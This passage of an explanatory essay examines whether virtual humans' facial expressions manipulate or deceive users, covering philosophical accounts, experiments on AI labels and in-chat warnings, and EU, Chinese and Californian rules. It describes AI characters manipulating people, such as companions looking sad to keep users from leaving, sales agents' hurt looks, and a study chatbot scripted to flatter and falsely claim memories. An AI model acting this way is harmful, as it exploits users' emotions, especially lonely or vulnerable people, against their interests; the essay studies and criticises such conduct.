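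The nod is a good example of hidden influence because people reasonably assume that a listener who nods is following them. A developer who relies on this assumption to keep people talking is influencing them in a way they do not understand. This is manipulation even if talking does them good. The avatars whose smiles researchers secretly enhanced are an even clearer example.

### Influence that distorts judgment

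*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares manipulation to adjusting a person's psychological levers, which are beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to facts in proportion to their importance. People act manipulatively if they try to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals.

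In one example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. He is trying to make his preference count for more than it should, not to change Gretel's beliefs, since she already knows what he wants.

A hurt look on a sales agent works in much the same way. It draws the customer's attention to the agent's apparent feelings when she should be thinking about what the warranty costs and whether she needs it. A companion's sad look similarly prompts the user to weigh its apparent feelings against their own need for sleep. On Noggle's account, whether the customer or user notices this does not affect whether the display is manipulative.

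He also accepts that emotional influence can move people closer to the ideals, and calls this non-rational counselling. For example, it is not manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight. A tutor's pleased look can be counselling if the student has made real progress, because it makes the student notice something that matters. The interviewer's warmth can also be counselling if the patient is more afraid of being judged than the situation warrants.

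The account works less well when software chooses the expression. Noggle measures manipulation against the influencer's own view of what is ideal for the other person. On this view, a child who sulks because she truly believes her wishes matter most is selfish but not manipulative. So a designer who sincerely thinks lonely users are better off staying does not manipulate them with a sad face. If a company keeps the sad face only because it did well in a test, perhaps nobody intended to lead users astray.

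*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) quotes a definition by Anne Barnhill. She calls influence manipulative if it directly makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically or probably against that person's interests. The definition does not mention the influencer's view, so it covers the wounded look whoever or whatever selected it. But applying it requires a judgment about which emotions are appropriate toward a virtual character. Pity might seem misplaced if the character feels nothing, yet people pity characters in films and nobody thinks their judgment has failed.

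Other philosophers count some forms of pressure as manipulation, even when nothing is hidden and nobody is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but agrees in order to stay on good terms. Noggle's later theory (2025) explains such cases as weakness of will, in which people give in against their better judgment.

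This fits a user who knows he should be asleep but cannot bring himself to leave the sad companion. It fits less well if he stays another minute to be polite, since he may think politeness is worth the time. The difference matters because, in the farewell study, most people who answered a chatbot's appeal just said goodbye again.

### Influence that ignores the person's reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. He borrows an example from Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. Mike keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. Janice can see what he is doing, but most people would still call it manipulation.

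Klenk also objects that if noticing an influence stops it from being manipulation, as the hidden-influence view implies, then whether a salesman manipulates a customer depends on how alert the customer is. Governments could also claim to have ended manipulation by educating the public, without requiring anyone to stop trying to manipulate people. In the sales agent example, a company could keep the hurt look and just make sure customers recognized it.

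In his own account, manipulation is careless influence. A person M acts manipulatively towards another person S if M uses some method to get S to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing so. M can therefore act manipulatively even when S has excellent reasons.

Of the three accounts, Klenk's explains most directly what is wrong with optimizing a virtual human's expressions for session length. A company that chooses whichever expressions keep users in a session longest ignores whether those expressions give users a reason to stay, even if the company hides nothing and wishes nobody harm.

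If manipulation is careless influence, whether a tutor's pleased look is manipulative depends on why the developer chose it. A developer might make the tutor look pleased at real progress so that students notice what they have learned, in which case the look shows them a reason to continue. If the developer chose the look only because it increases practice time, it is manipulative, even when the student has just made real progress. Two identical smiles could therefore differ in whether they are manipulative, and a student could not tell which kind she was seeing.

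Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and suspects that it is often permissible, for instance when parents influence small children. If a clinic chose a warm interviewer only because patients tell her more, that would be manipulation in his sense, but not necessarily wrong. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes more smoothly, which is much of what a warm interviewer does. Under the working definition used so far, influence has to be wrongful to count as manipulation, so only some of what Klenk and Cohen describe would qualify.

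### Whether a displayed emotion deceives

Deception is a separate charge, because a guilt trip can manipulate someone without causing a false belief, and a false belief can be harmless. The argument that a character deceives people by displaying emotions has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The character's face shows an emotion, such as sadness at a goodbye.
2. The display leads some users to believe that the character feels this emotion.
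3. The character does not feel it.
4. A display that causes a false belief deceives the person who forms it, whether or not anyone intended this.
5. Therefore, the display deceives these users.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, defend this argument as it applies to robots and concentrate on the fourth premise. The viceroy butterfly deceives birds without any intention, because it is good to eat but has the markings of a monarch, which birds avoid. People can also deceive others without meaning to. Manufacturers make baby dolls as toys, but some people with dementia believe the dolls are real babies, try to feed them and give up their own beds for them.

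Other researchers, including Sorell and Draper, think deception requires somebody to create a false belief on purpose. The disagreement matters when deciding whom to blame, but a user who thinks a character cares about him is mistaken either way. The fourth premise does need some limit, because it would be odd to say that a tree stump deceived someone who mistook it for a bear. The Sharkeys' examples are more convincing because the dolls, like robots, are built to resemble something that people care for.

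The Sharkeys judge deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, so they do not think all of it is wrong. They accept that Paro, a robotic seal, can improve the well-being of vulnerable people. They worry, for example, that relatives will visit an older person less because a robot seems to be meeting her social needs, and that children will confide in connected toys without knowing how companies might use what they say. They acknowledge that the risks for children are speculative, since it would be unethical to test what happens to a child who has only robots for company. On this view, the nod may deceive people without wronging them, while whether the companion wrongs them depends largely on its long-term effects.

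The second premise is an empirical claim, and people can respond to a display without believing it, much as they can be polite to a computer. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher describes an argument by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel that emotional cues trigger immediate reactions that require no false belief. If they are right, a sad face can keep a user engaged even when he knows the character is not sad. The display would not deceive him, but it could still manipulate him on Noggle's or Klenk's account.

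Danaher himself challenges the third premise with a position he calls ethical behaviorism. Nobody can directly observe another person's feelings, so people have to judge by behavior, and he argues that they should judge robots the same way. If a robot consistently behaves in all the ways a caring friend would, people are entitled to treat its care as genuine. This position concerns the evidence for feelings and leaves open what feelings are. He thinks facts about brains and biology do not override behavior, because people would not dismiss the feelings of someone who behaved normally but turned out to lack much of the usual brain tissue.

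Danaher separates three kinds of deception that critics often treat as one. In external state deception, a robot misleads people about the world. A virtual doctor could do this with its face alone, by looking alarmed at a harmless test result so that the patient would pay for treatment. In superficial state deception, a robot signals an emotion or ability that it lacks. Danaher thinks this usually isn't deception, because the signals are the best available evidence of whether the robot has that emotion or ability. In hidden state deception, a robot conceals an ability or purpose that it has, for example by turning its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. He considers this the most serious kind and calls it betrayal.

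Ethical behaviorism is only a limited defense of current virtual humans, because it requires judging all of their behavior. Danaher says a robot may be a false friend if it sometimes shows affection and at other times acts against its user's interests. By that standard, a virtual companion that looks sad at midnight and encourages its user to stay up could be a false friend.

In some cases, there is also better evidence than behavior. Anyone who read TANDE's code would know that a timer had produced the nods and would not need to infer attention from them. Behavior is also weaker evidence when a company has selected it to be convincing, as the Bayes example showed for smiles. These objections show that when a separate, much simpler program produces a nod or a smile, it is poor evidence that a large language model has feelings, but they do not settle whether the model could have them.

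Danaher adds that people should ask whose motives a robot's signals serve, a question named after Cyrano de Bergerac, who secretly wrote another man's love letters. The customer who wonders whether the sales agent is truly hurt may be asking the wrong question, because the purpose that matters to her is the seller's.

### Levels of anthropomorphic deception

In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) propose a scale for how far a system misleads people into thinking it is like a human. They ask whether the system presents itself as having human-likeness (in appearance or behavior), agency (goals and actions of its own) and selfhood (a lasting identity with feelings and beliefs).

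| Level | What the system claims | Example | When they think it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | A delivery robot that does not speak | No special justification needed |
| 1 | Human-likeness, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that looks up information | Should be standard for most uses |
| 2 | Human-likeness and agency, without reminders | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you! Keep going!" | With a strong reason, such as better learning or health |
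| 3 | All three | A system that says "I will miss you if you die" to prevent a suicide | In rare cases, such as life or death |

The scale gives designers a reason to justify each human-like feature instead of adding it by default. Babel and colleagues also point out its drawbacks. Research casts doubt on whether a robot that keeps reminding people it is only a machine can be an effective tutor or companion. A level 2 tutor for children raises what Babel and colleagues call the "Santa Claus AI" problem, because somebody has to decide when and how to tell the child that the tutor is not a person.

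It is unclear which level of the scale applies to a facial expression. Claims to have emotions belong to level 3, so if an expression counts as a claim, a companion that looks sad at log-off would need a life-or-death justification, and so would a tutor that looks pleased. If it does not count, the sales agent could say "I'm just an AI" and stay at level 1 while looking as hurt as the seller wants. The scale measures how much a system claims about itself, but exploitation depends more on what the company uses the claim for.

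Babel and colleagues call their framework a preliminary draft, and it contains tensions. They define deception as deliberate but also apply the term to human-like design that misleads people unintentionally. They call artificial selfhood an explicit lie but decline to say whether AI could be sentient. Anyone who accepts the third premise of the deception argument without a theory of which systems have feelings will find this second tension hard to avoid.

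### Cuteness as a dark pattern

Some designs influence people without suggesting that the system feels anything. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) defines dark patterns, also called deceptive patterns, as intentional design choices that benefit a third party at the user's expense. One example is confirmshaming, in which a website uses an emotional appeal to discourage people from making a particular choice. The sales agent's hurt look makes the same kind of appeal through a facial expression.

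Cuteness can serve the same purpose. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, mention Lacey and Caudwell's work on home robots whose cuteness evokes emotional responses that help to collect data. A robot with large eyes and a round body looks harmless, so its owner may welcome it into rooms where a plain security camera would feel intrusive.

The owner of a cute robot may not notice the connection between its charm and the data it collects. If so, the influence is hidden in the sense that matters to Susser and colleagues. The usual argument about fake emotions does not apply, because cuteness is not a false statement and everyone can see it. If the charm distracts people from the camera, the case also resembles the robot with averted eyes. A cute animal-shaped robot could influence people this way at level 0 or 1 of the anthropomorphic scale,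 because it does not need to seem human.

An experiment with voices suggests how strong such cues can be. Zhang and colleagues had 36 people listen to female synthetic voices speaking Mandarin. In a shopping task, an authoritative voice raised the rate at which people chose the promoted option from 2.9 to 61.7 percent. The paper also reports this as an increase of more than 2,000 percent, a figure that sounds so large partly because hardly anyone chose the option otherwise. Emotional and friendly voices often worked best at moderate strength, and participants often did not notice the manipulation. The study did not test faces or cuteness, but a designer can adjust a face just as finely.

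The definition of a dark pattern has the same problem as Noggle's account. Baroni and colleagues distinguish deceptive patterns, which are intentional, from poor designs that result from ignorance or inexperience. A wounded look that a company keeps because it lengthened sessions in a test fits neither description well, since the company intended the longer sessions but may not have intended the look.

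### Expression as an understood convention

The best defense of expressive characters is that people already encounter a lot of performed emotion. An actor cries without being sad, and a receptionist smiles at strangers because it is part of the job. These performances deceive nobody if everyone knows the convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites playing on the emotions in drama as an example of manipulation that may not be wrong at all.

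*How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares technological illusions to magic and performance. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Coeckelbergh's view is that the designer, the machine and the user create the illusion together, much as a magician does with an audience that knows there is a trick.

*Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015) makes a similar defense, separating the charge of deception into three claims: that robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. The paper answers the first claim by arguing that machines without consciousness have no intentions, and that designers usually want people to accept their robots and wish them no harm. It answers the second by pointing out that people already respond to artificial characters in films and games, and that no one objects to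 films for young children in which rabbits talk and show feelings. It argues that people need a robot's emotional responses to suit the situation, whether or not they are authentic. The paper still advises today's designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid making ones that seem deceptive.

This is a good defense of the interviewer and the tutor. Patients know that a nurse's warmth is partly professional, and it helps them anyway. If a virtual interviewer is warm in the same way and for the same purpose, the patient has little reason to complain. The defense is weaker for the nod, because people expect even a professional listener who nods to have heard what they said.

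The defense is weakest for the sales agent and the companion, because each uses the performance to get something from its audience. The companion looks sad because the user is trying to leave, and its sad face can delay him, whereas a film ends on time however sad the actors look. Professional warmth also has limits that people rely on. Convention excuses a receptionist's smile, but she would break that convention if she looked hurt whenever a visitor wanted to go home.

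Some people do not know the convention. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that people with a reasonable knowledge of robotics can enjoy the illusion, but think this is less likely for very young children and for older people with cognitive limitations. They cite a study in which toddlers bonded over five months with a robot at their day-care center. Unlike a film about a talking rabbit, an interactive character can prompt a child to share secrets and send them to a toy company.

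Most lonely adults know that a companion is software, and it would be condescending to assume they cannot enjoy the fiction. They are still at risk, because someone with few other people to talk to has more to lose by upsetting the companion, or by seeming to. A company that uses their loneliness to keep them online is exploiting a weakness, and if it can detect loneliness from their conversations, it can target them individually.

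Knowing the convention also does not stop people from reacting automatically. Baroni and colleagues cite research in which interfaces manipulated people who were aware of the manipulation, and in the phone negotiation the agent's emotions influenced people even though they knew they were facing a computer. Experiments that varied what people believed about the agent suggest that knowledge offers some protection, but researchers do not yet know when it does. An automatic reaction is not wrong in itself, since people also cry at films without deciding to.

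A company is responsible for choosing the expression that sells the most warranties, even though any face will influence people somehow. A developer might defend the choice by saying that even a neutral face affects trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defense of subtle influences with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but a man still may not bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

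### Four questions about the five cases

The philosophical accounts require information that users rarely have, such as what a designer intended. Four practical questions are easier to ask, though none is reliable alone. The answers below are judgments, and researchers have not tested most of those about explanation.

| | Does the display track anything true? | Whose interests does it serve? | Would it still work if explained? | Can the user easily refuse? |
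|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nod | No, the software has not processed the words | The user's, if talking helps | Perhaps less well | There is no request to refuse |
| Interviewer | Yes, if the clinic wants to help | The patient's | Probably | Yes, if treatment does not depend on talking |
| Tutor | Yes, the student's progress | The student's and the company's | Probably | Not if the school requires the tutor |
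| Sales agent | Only that a sale is at risk | The seller's | Perhaps less well | Yes, but it feels awkward |
| Companion | Only that the user is leaving | The company's, and perhaps the user's | Possibly, as a guilt trip does | With one tap, but it feels unkind |

One test for manipulation is whether a display tracks anything true. This test flags the nod and the virtual doctor who looks alarmed at a harmless result, but it misses some manipulation. A companion that looks sad only when the user is leaving accurately tracks a fact about the situation. Software that shows a teenager an advertisement when it detects that she feels worthless also responds to something true. The test can also be too strict, because a sympathetic face may help a patient even if nothing in the software corresponds to sympathy.

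Asking whose interests a display serves comes closest to what worries most people about companions. As a test for manipulation, it fails for the friends who secretly post articles to keep someone sober, since they influence her for her own good without her knowledge. The answer is also often unclear, because a tutor that teaches well can benefit its students and also earn its company a profit. For companions, the answer depends on whether longer use helps or harms users, and researchers still disagree about that.

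One test for hidden influence is whether a display would still work if it were explained. Mike's guilt trip passes, since Janice understands it and cancels anyway. The chatbot's promise of one more thing would also pass if it worked just as well on people who knew its purpose. Harmless displays, however, may fail. A random nod might comfort people less once they know about the timer, but that does not show that it harmed them before. There is some reason for optimism about the interviewer, because people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged.

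Researchers could test this by showing customers a sales agent with either a hurt or a neutral face when they hesitate to buy a warranty, and telling half of each group beforehand that the seller chose the agent's expressions to increase sales. If the explanation removed the effect of the hurt look, the look had relied on customers misunderstanding it. If the effect remained, researchers would still need to ask customers later whether the look should have influenced their decision. Customers who said it should not have, but who bought the warranty because of it, would have given in to pressure that the explanation could not remove.

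The ease of refusing matters most when a display works through pressure. It is a poor test for hidden influence, because people may never think of refusing even when it would be easy. Ease also depends on more than the number of taps, since a user may find it hard to close an app if he feels that he is abandoning someone. A virtual tutor's pleased look at a student's progress is not manipulative, even if she has to use that tutor and so cannot refuse it.

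Adding up the answers would not give a sensible score, because one serious failure can outweigh three good answers. The sales agent is the clearest case of manipulation, because its hurt look serves the seller by making refusal unpleasant and gives the customer no reason to want the warranty. The companion comes close, depending on how strongly its sad face discourages the user from leaving and whether the company targets people who find it hard to leave. The nod is misleading, but present evidence suggests it does little to change people's choices. It would be more serious if a company used it to get people to reveal information they would otherwise keep private.

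Different facts would change the other cases too. If the clinic sold the patient's answers to an insurer, the interviewer's warmth would help the clinic betray him. If the tutor looked as pleased at wrong answers as at right ones because this kept families subscribed, its smile would mislead the student about her work. But a sales agent could look worried because the customer is about to buy a warranty that duplicates one she already has. That look would draw her attention to a fact that matters to her decision, and the agent could explain it if she asked.

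## What labels, warnings and law change

The simplest way to correct a false impression of a virtual human is to tell people it is software. Lawmakers in the EU, China and California have turned to such notices. A notice protects people from a persuasive face only if knowing the face is artificial makes it less persuasive.

### Believing that a character is human or artificial

Astrid von der Pütten, Nicole Krämer and colleagues tested this in 2010 with 83 people and the Rapport Agent. They told some participants that a program controlled the character and others that another person did, and varied whether the character responded to the speaker. This belief made almost no difference to how people rated the character or behaved toward it, while the character's responsiveness affected both. But comparing two groups of about 40 people will usually miss a difference smaller than 0.6 standard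 deviations.

In 2015, Jesse Fox and colleagues pooled 32 studies and found that characters people took for humans influenced them more than characters they took for programs.

De Melo's negotiation study suggests that an AI label could make customers less influenced by a virtual human's angry face. But the lower fear of judgment in the SimSensei interviews suggests that a label could also make users more willing to confide in a company that stores what they say.

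These experiments compare people who think they are talking to a human and people who think they are talking to a program. Most adults who pay for an animated companion already know it is software, so they learn nothing from a label.

### An AI label on dental instructions

In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026) tested an AI label on advice that viewers had good reason to follow. In December 2023, they asked 650 adults in the United States to imagine having dental implant surgery and showed each of them one of five videos with the same instructions. Three groups saw a real woman, a nearly photographic AI avatar or a stylized animated one. The other two groups saw the same AI avatars but learned that AI had generated the video.

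| Speaker | Would follow the instructions (1–7) | Would return to the dentist (1–7) | Correct answers (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real woman | 6.52 | 6.48 | 4.69 |
| Lifelike avatar | 6.53 | 6.32 | 4.59 |
| Lifelike avatar, labeled | 6.36 | 6.17 | 4.61 |
| Animated avatar | 6.27 | 5.97 | 4.56 |
| Animated avatar, labeled | 6.42 | 6.16 | 4.52 |

Benadof and colleagues conclude that disclosure made people less likely to return to the dentist. However, they compared each labeled avatar with the real woman, so both the face and the label differed. In a fairer comparison, between the same avatar with and without the label, willingness to return was 0.16 points lower with the label for the lifelike avatar and 0.19 points higher for the animated one. Judging by the published standard errors, chance could easily have produced both differences.

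The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the label had any effect, though average ratings were close to the top of the scale, so the label had little room to raise them. It also provides little evidence about labels on a character used to get something from the viewer.

In a second experiment, 256 people saw either a male or a female lifelike avatar. Women were more willing to follow the male avatar's instructions than the female avatar's (6.69 against 6.37), while men showed no significant difference. The result for women is borderline (p = .05). If it replicates, a company could choose a speaker's apparent gender to suit each viewer, and a notice that the speaker is artificial would not reveal that choice.

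### Labels that disclose a commercial purpose

A more informative label would include the character's purpose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested such a label in a text-only shop. Across two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep from a catalog in which the researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot was told to promote those books, 61.2 percent of its customers picked one, compared with 22.4 percent of people who used an ordinary search page.

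Another group was warned that the same kind of chatbot would promote some products, then talked to it and saw the word "Sponsored" beside those products. Of this group, 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book. The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, although the margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points.

The label helped people identify the promoted books. The researchers' score for identifying them, on which anyone who noticed no bias gets zero, rose from 17.9 to 35.1 percent. But after the researchers explained the experiment and again offered a dollar in exchange for the book, the share of people keeping it fell by about five points in both the labeled and unlabeled groups. Some people had apparently seen the label without realizing what it implied about the chatbot's advice.

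### Warnings at the moment of influence

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested warnings that appear during a conversation. They asked 150 people to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. In ten of its 28 messages, the chatbot followed instructions to manipulate the user, for example by flattering them, favoring one hotel or claiming to remember the smell of bread. After each of these messages, the participant could accept or reject the chatbot's suggestion.

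Separate software checked every message for manipulation. In two of the five groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the software detected any, named the suspected tactic and asked a question about it. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type an answer before continuing. Two more groups learned about the tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. The last group got no help.

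| Help given | Manipulative messages flagged | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Explanation beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Explanation and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required an answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

All participants could flag suspicious messages at any time, but 80 percent flagged none of the manipulative ones. The dismissable warning was the only form of help that significantly reduced compliance. Half of the people without help chose a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative, compared with 13 percent of those who got this warning. Requiring an answer had no detectable benefit, and people may have resented the interruption or typed something arbitrary to get past it.

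The reduction of 18 percentage points is large, but with 30 people per group the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 28. The researchers counted about four barks per participant at messages with no scripted manipulation, roughly a third of all the dog's alerts. The warning may therefore have worked because people considered each tactic, or because frequent barking made them wary of the chatbot in general. Adding a group with barks at random moments would separate these explanations, much as replayed nods did for the Rapport Agent.

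Messages that claim human feelings or memories come closest to what a sad face conveys. People flagged these messages most often, at 14 percent, yet followed the accompanying suggestions 73.3 percent of the time. Noticing a tactic is evidently not the same as resisting it, which fits the philosophers' point that manipulation need not be hidden.

The experiment used only text. To warn about a character's facial expressions, the software would have to analyze the video or receive the expression commands from the company. The warning came from an animated animal, and the study did not test whether a plain sentence would have worked as well.

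### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2, 2025. The ban covers subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A system that uses one breaks the law only if all of these conditions hold:

- the technique aims to distort a person's behavior materially, or has that effect;
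- it appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision;
- the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

This wording doesn't limit the ban to language, so it can cover a facial expression. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not intend the harm. But the word "purposefully" is open to dispute when an automated test has selected a wounded look that nobody designed. The requirement of significant harm is even harder to meet, since most expressions that sell a warranty or delay a goodbye harm each person only a little.

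A second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it again requires significant harm. Loneliness is not listed, though a lawyer could argue that severe isolation is a social situation. An adult who simply has few friends may not qualify.

The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a school's virtual tutor may not use a webcam to judge whether a student is bored. The ban doesn't restrict the emotions the tutor itself expresses, so it could still look delighted at every answer.

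The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026. A provider must tell people that they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* lists the other duties, which cover synthetic content, emotion recognition, deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest. An app that infers emotions from a user's face at home must therefore tell the user, but none of these duties requires a company to explain why its character looks sad.

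The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the Act's dates. Generators of synthetic images, sound or text that were on the market before August 2026 had until December 2, 2026 to mark their output in a form software can detect. The detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition where it is legal, will apply from December 2, 2027.

According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act and its transparency rules on August 2. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises applications built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, such as xAI's Grok companions. National authorities generally supervise a small app that runs on another company's model.

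The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines, and it may need all of these powers. A user or journalist can film a virtual human's distressed face, but only the company's records show which other faces the company tested and why it chose that one.

### China's rules on humanlike AI

China's rules, which took effect in mid-July 2026, directly address emotional dependence on AI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*, reports that they bar minors from relationships with AI and require companies to alert a user's emergency contact if the user appears to be in a mental crisis. According to the article, one motive is the government's worry that people who love a chatbot will not marry or have children. The rules therefore serve the government's family policy as well as protecting users' own choices, and these aims can conflict if an adult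 is content with a virtual partner.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally through text, images, sound or video, which includes an animated face. Under the draft, providers could not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, or use "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. They had to remind users to take a break after two hours and make it easy to leave a companion.

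These clauses did not require proof of significant harm, so a regulator could have acted earlier than the EU's ban allows. Without that requirement, however, the clauses were vague, because almost any likable character could encourage some dependence.

The draft relied heavily on providers to detect breaches, requiring them to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. Larger services also had to submit security assessments to the authorities. Assessing users' emotions and dependence creates a risk, because a company could also use the results to target lonely users.

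### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The definition mentions humanlike features, so a talking character with a face can qualify. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so it probably leaves out many virtual sales agents.

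The law mostly covers notices and dangerous content. An operator must disclose that the companion is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the companion is not human and that it is time for a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from minors.

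None of this regulates emotional expression itself. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part before passing the final version.

Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They do not have to prove that the company meant to harm them. A missing notice is easy to prove with a screenshot, but it would be hard to prove that an expression was manipulative, even if the law covered it.

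### A distressed face at cancellation

Suppose an adult who pays 15 euros a month for a companion app opens the cancellation page, and the character's eyes fill with tears. The app has said from the start that the character is AI, and the cancel button still works. The user hesitates, closes the page and pays for another month.

In the EU, the character's face could count as a manipulative technique, and it changed the user's decision. A regulator would still have to show that the face appreciably impaired his ability to decide and that significant harm was likely. A loss of fifteen euros would hardly count as significant harm. The case would be stronger if the user were in debt or the character had helped isolate him from other people. Because the ban also mentions harm to a group, a regulator might try to add up small losses across many customers, but that argument is uncertain. The transparency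 duties would not help, since the company has already given the notice.

European consumer law may be a better tool than the AI Act. The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats disproportionate barriers to ending a contract as a sign of an aggressive practice, and it does not require significant harm. A court would have to decide whether a virtual human's tearful face counts as such a barrier if the cancel button works.

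The wording of China's draft fits the case more closely. The tears look like an emotional trap, and they discourage the user from leaving. The company could reply that it did not stop anyone, and that keeping a companion for another month is not unreasonable. A regulator could at least make its case without measuring the harm to each user.

The company has probably not violated SB 243. The user is an adult, knows that the character is AI and has not mentioned suicide. If he were 15 and the company knew it, the company would have to remind him to take breaks, but the law would still allow the character to cry.

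An investigator could fairly easily detect whether a virtual human tends to cry when users try to cancel. De Freitas and colleagues audited companion apps by sending scripted farewells, and an investigator could test video characters in a similar way by opening the cancellation page from many test accounts. Tears that appear there and rarely elsewhere would be good evidence of a pattern. To learn whether the tears change users' decisions, the investigator would need the company's data or an experiment.

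### Design and audit measures

A company could run that experiment itself by showing a neutral face to half the users who open the page. If 90 percent of users cancel after seeing the neutral face and 87 percent cancel after seeing the tearful one, the company would need about 1,800 users per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It should also ask both groups a month later whether they are glad they stayed or left. The company would have evidence against its design if the tearful face kept more people and more of them regretted staying.

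Commercial tests of virtual humans should include a calm version and one that shows the expression at an unrelated moment, as laboratory experiments have. If a company compares only two expressive versions, it can't tell how users would have responded to a calm one.

A tutor's developer can measure what students remember a week later instead of session length, and a clinic can check whether patients got suitable treatment. Sensible measures for a companion include users' sleep, their time with other people and whether they regret the time they spent with it.

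Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn recommend that commercial characters disclose their sponsors and persuasive aims, obtain meaningful consent to personalized persuasion and offer an easy way to decline. They did not test these safeguards in their experiment with the whale. Salvi's result suggests that disclosure alone may do little, so a company that adopts it should check whether it changes people's choices, not only whether they read the notice.

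| Measure | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|
| Switch the expression off | Yes, in laboratories, for example with TANDE's nods and the anime girl's face |
| Show the same expression at unrelated times | Yes, with the Rapport Agent's nods and with copied head movements |
| Measure users' well-being over weeks | Yes, with text and voice chatbots, but without isolating a face |
| Label promoted products | Yes, in a text-only shop, with no significant effect on choices |
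| Warn users during a conversation | Yes, in text, where a dismissable warning reduced compliance |
| Keep the face neutral when users cancel, buy or say goodbye | Not in the experiments described here |
| Let users turn expressiveness down | Not as a safeguard, although EmbodiedHead has a suitable setting |
| Record why the company chose each expression | Not in the experiments described here |

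Having a virtual human keep a neutral face while a user cancels is the easiest of the untried measures, and it is hard to see what the user would lose. Regulators would gain more from a log that links each expression to the test that selected it and the outcome that test measured. An inspector could then see whether a company kept a character's tears because they helped users or because they kept them subscribed.
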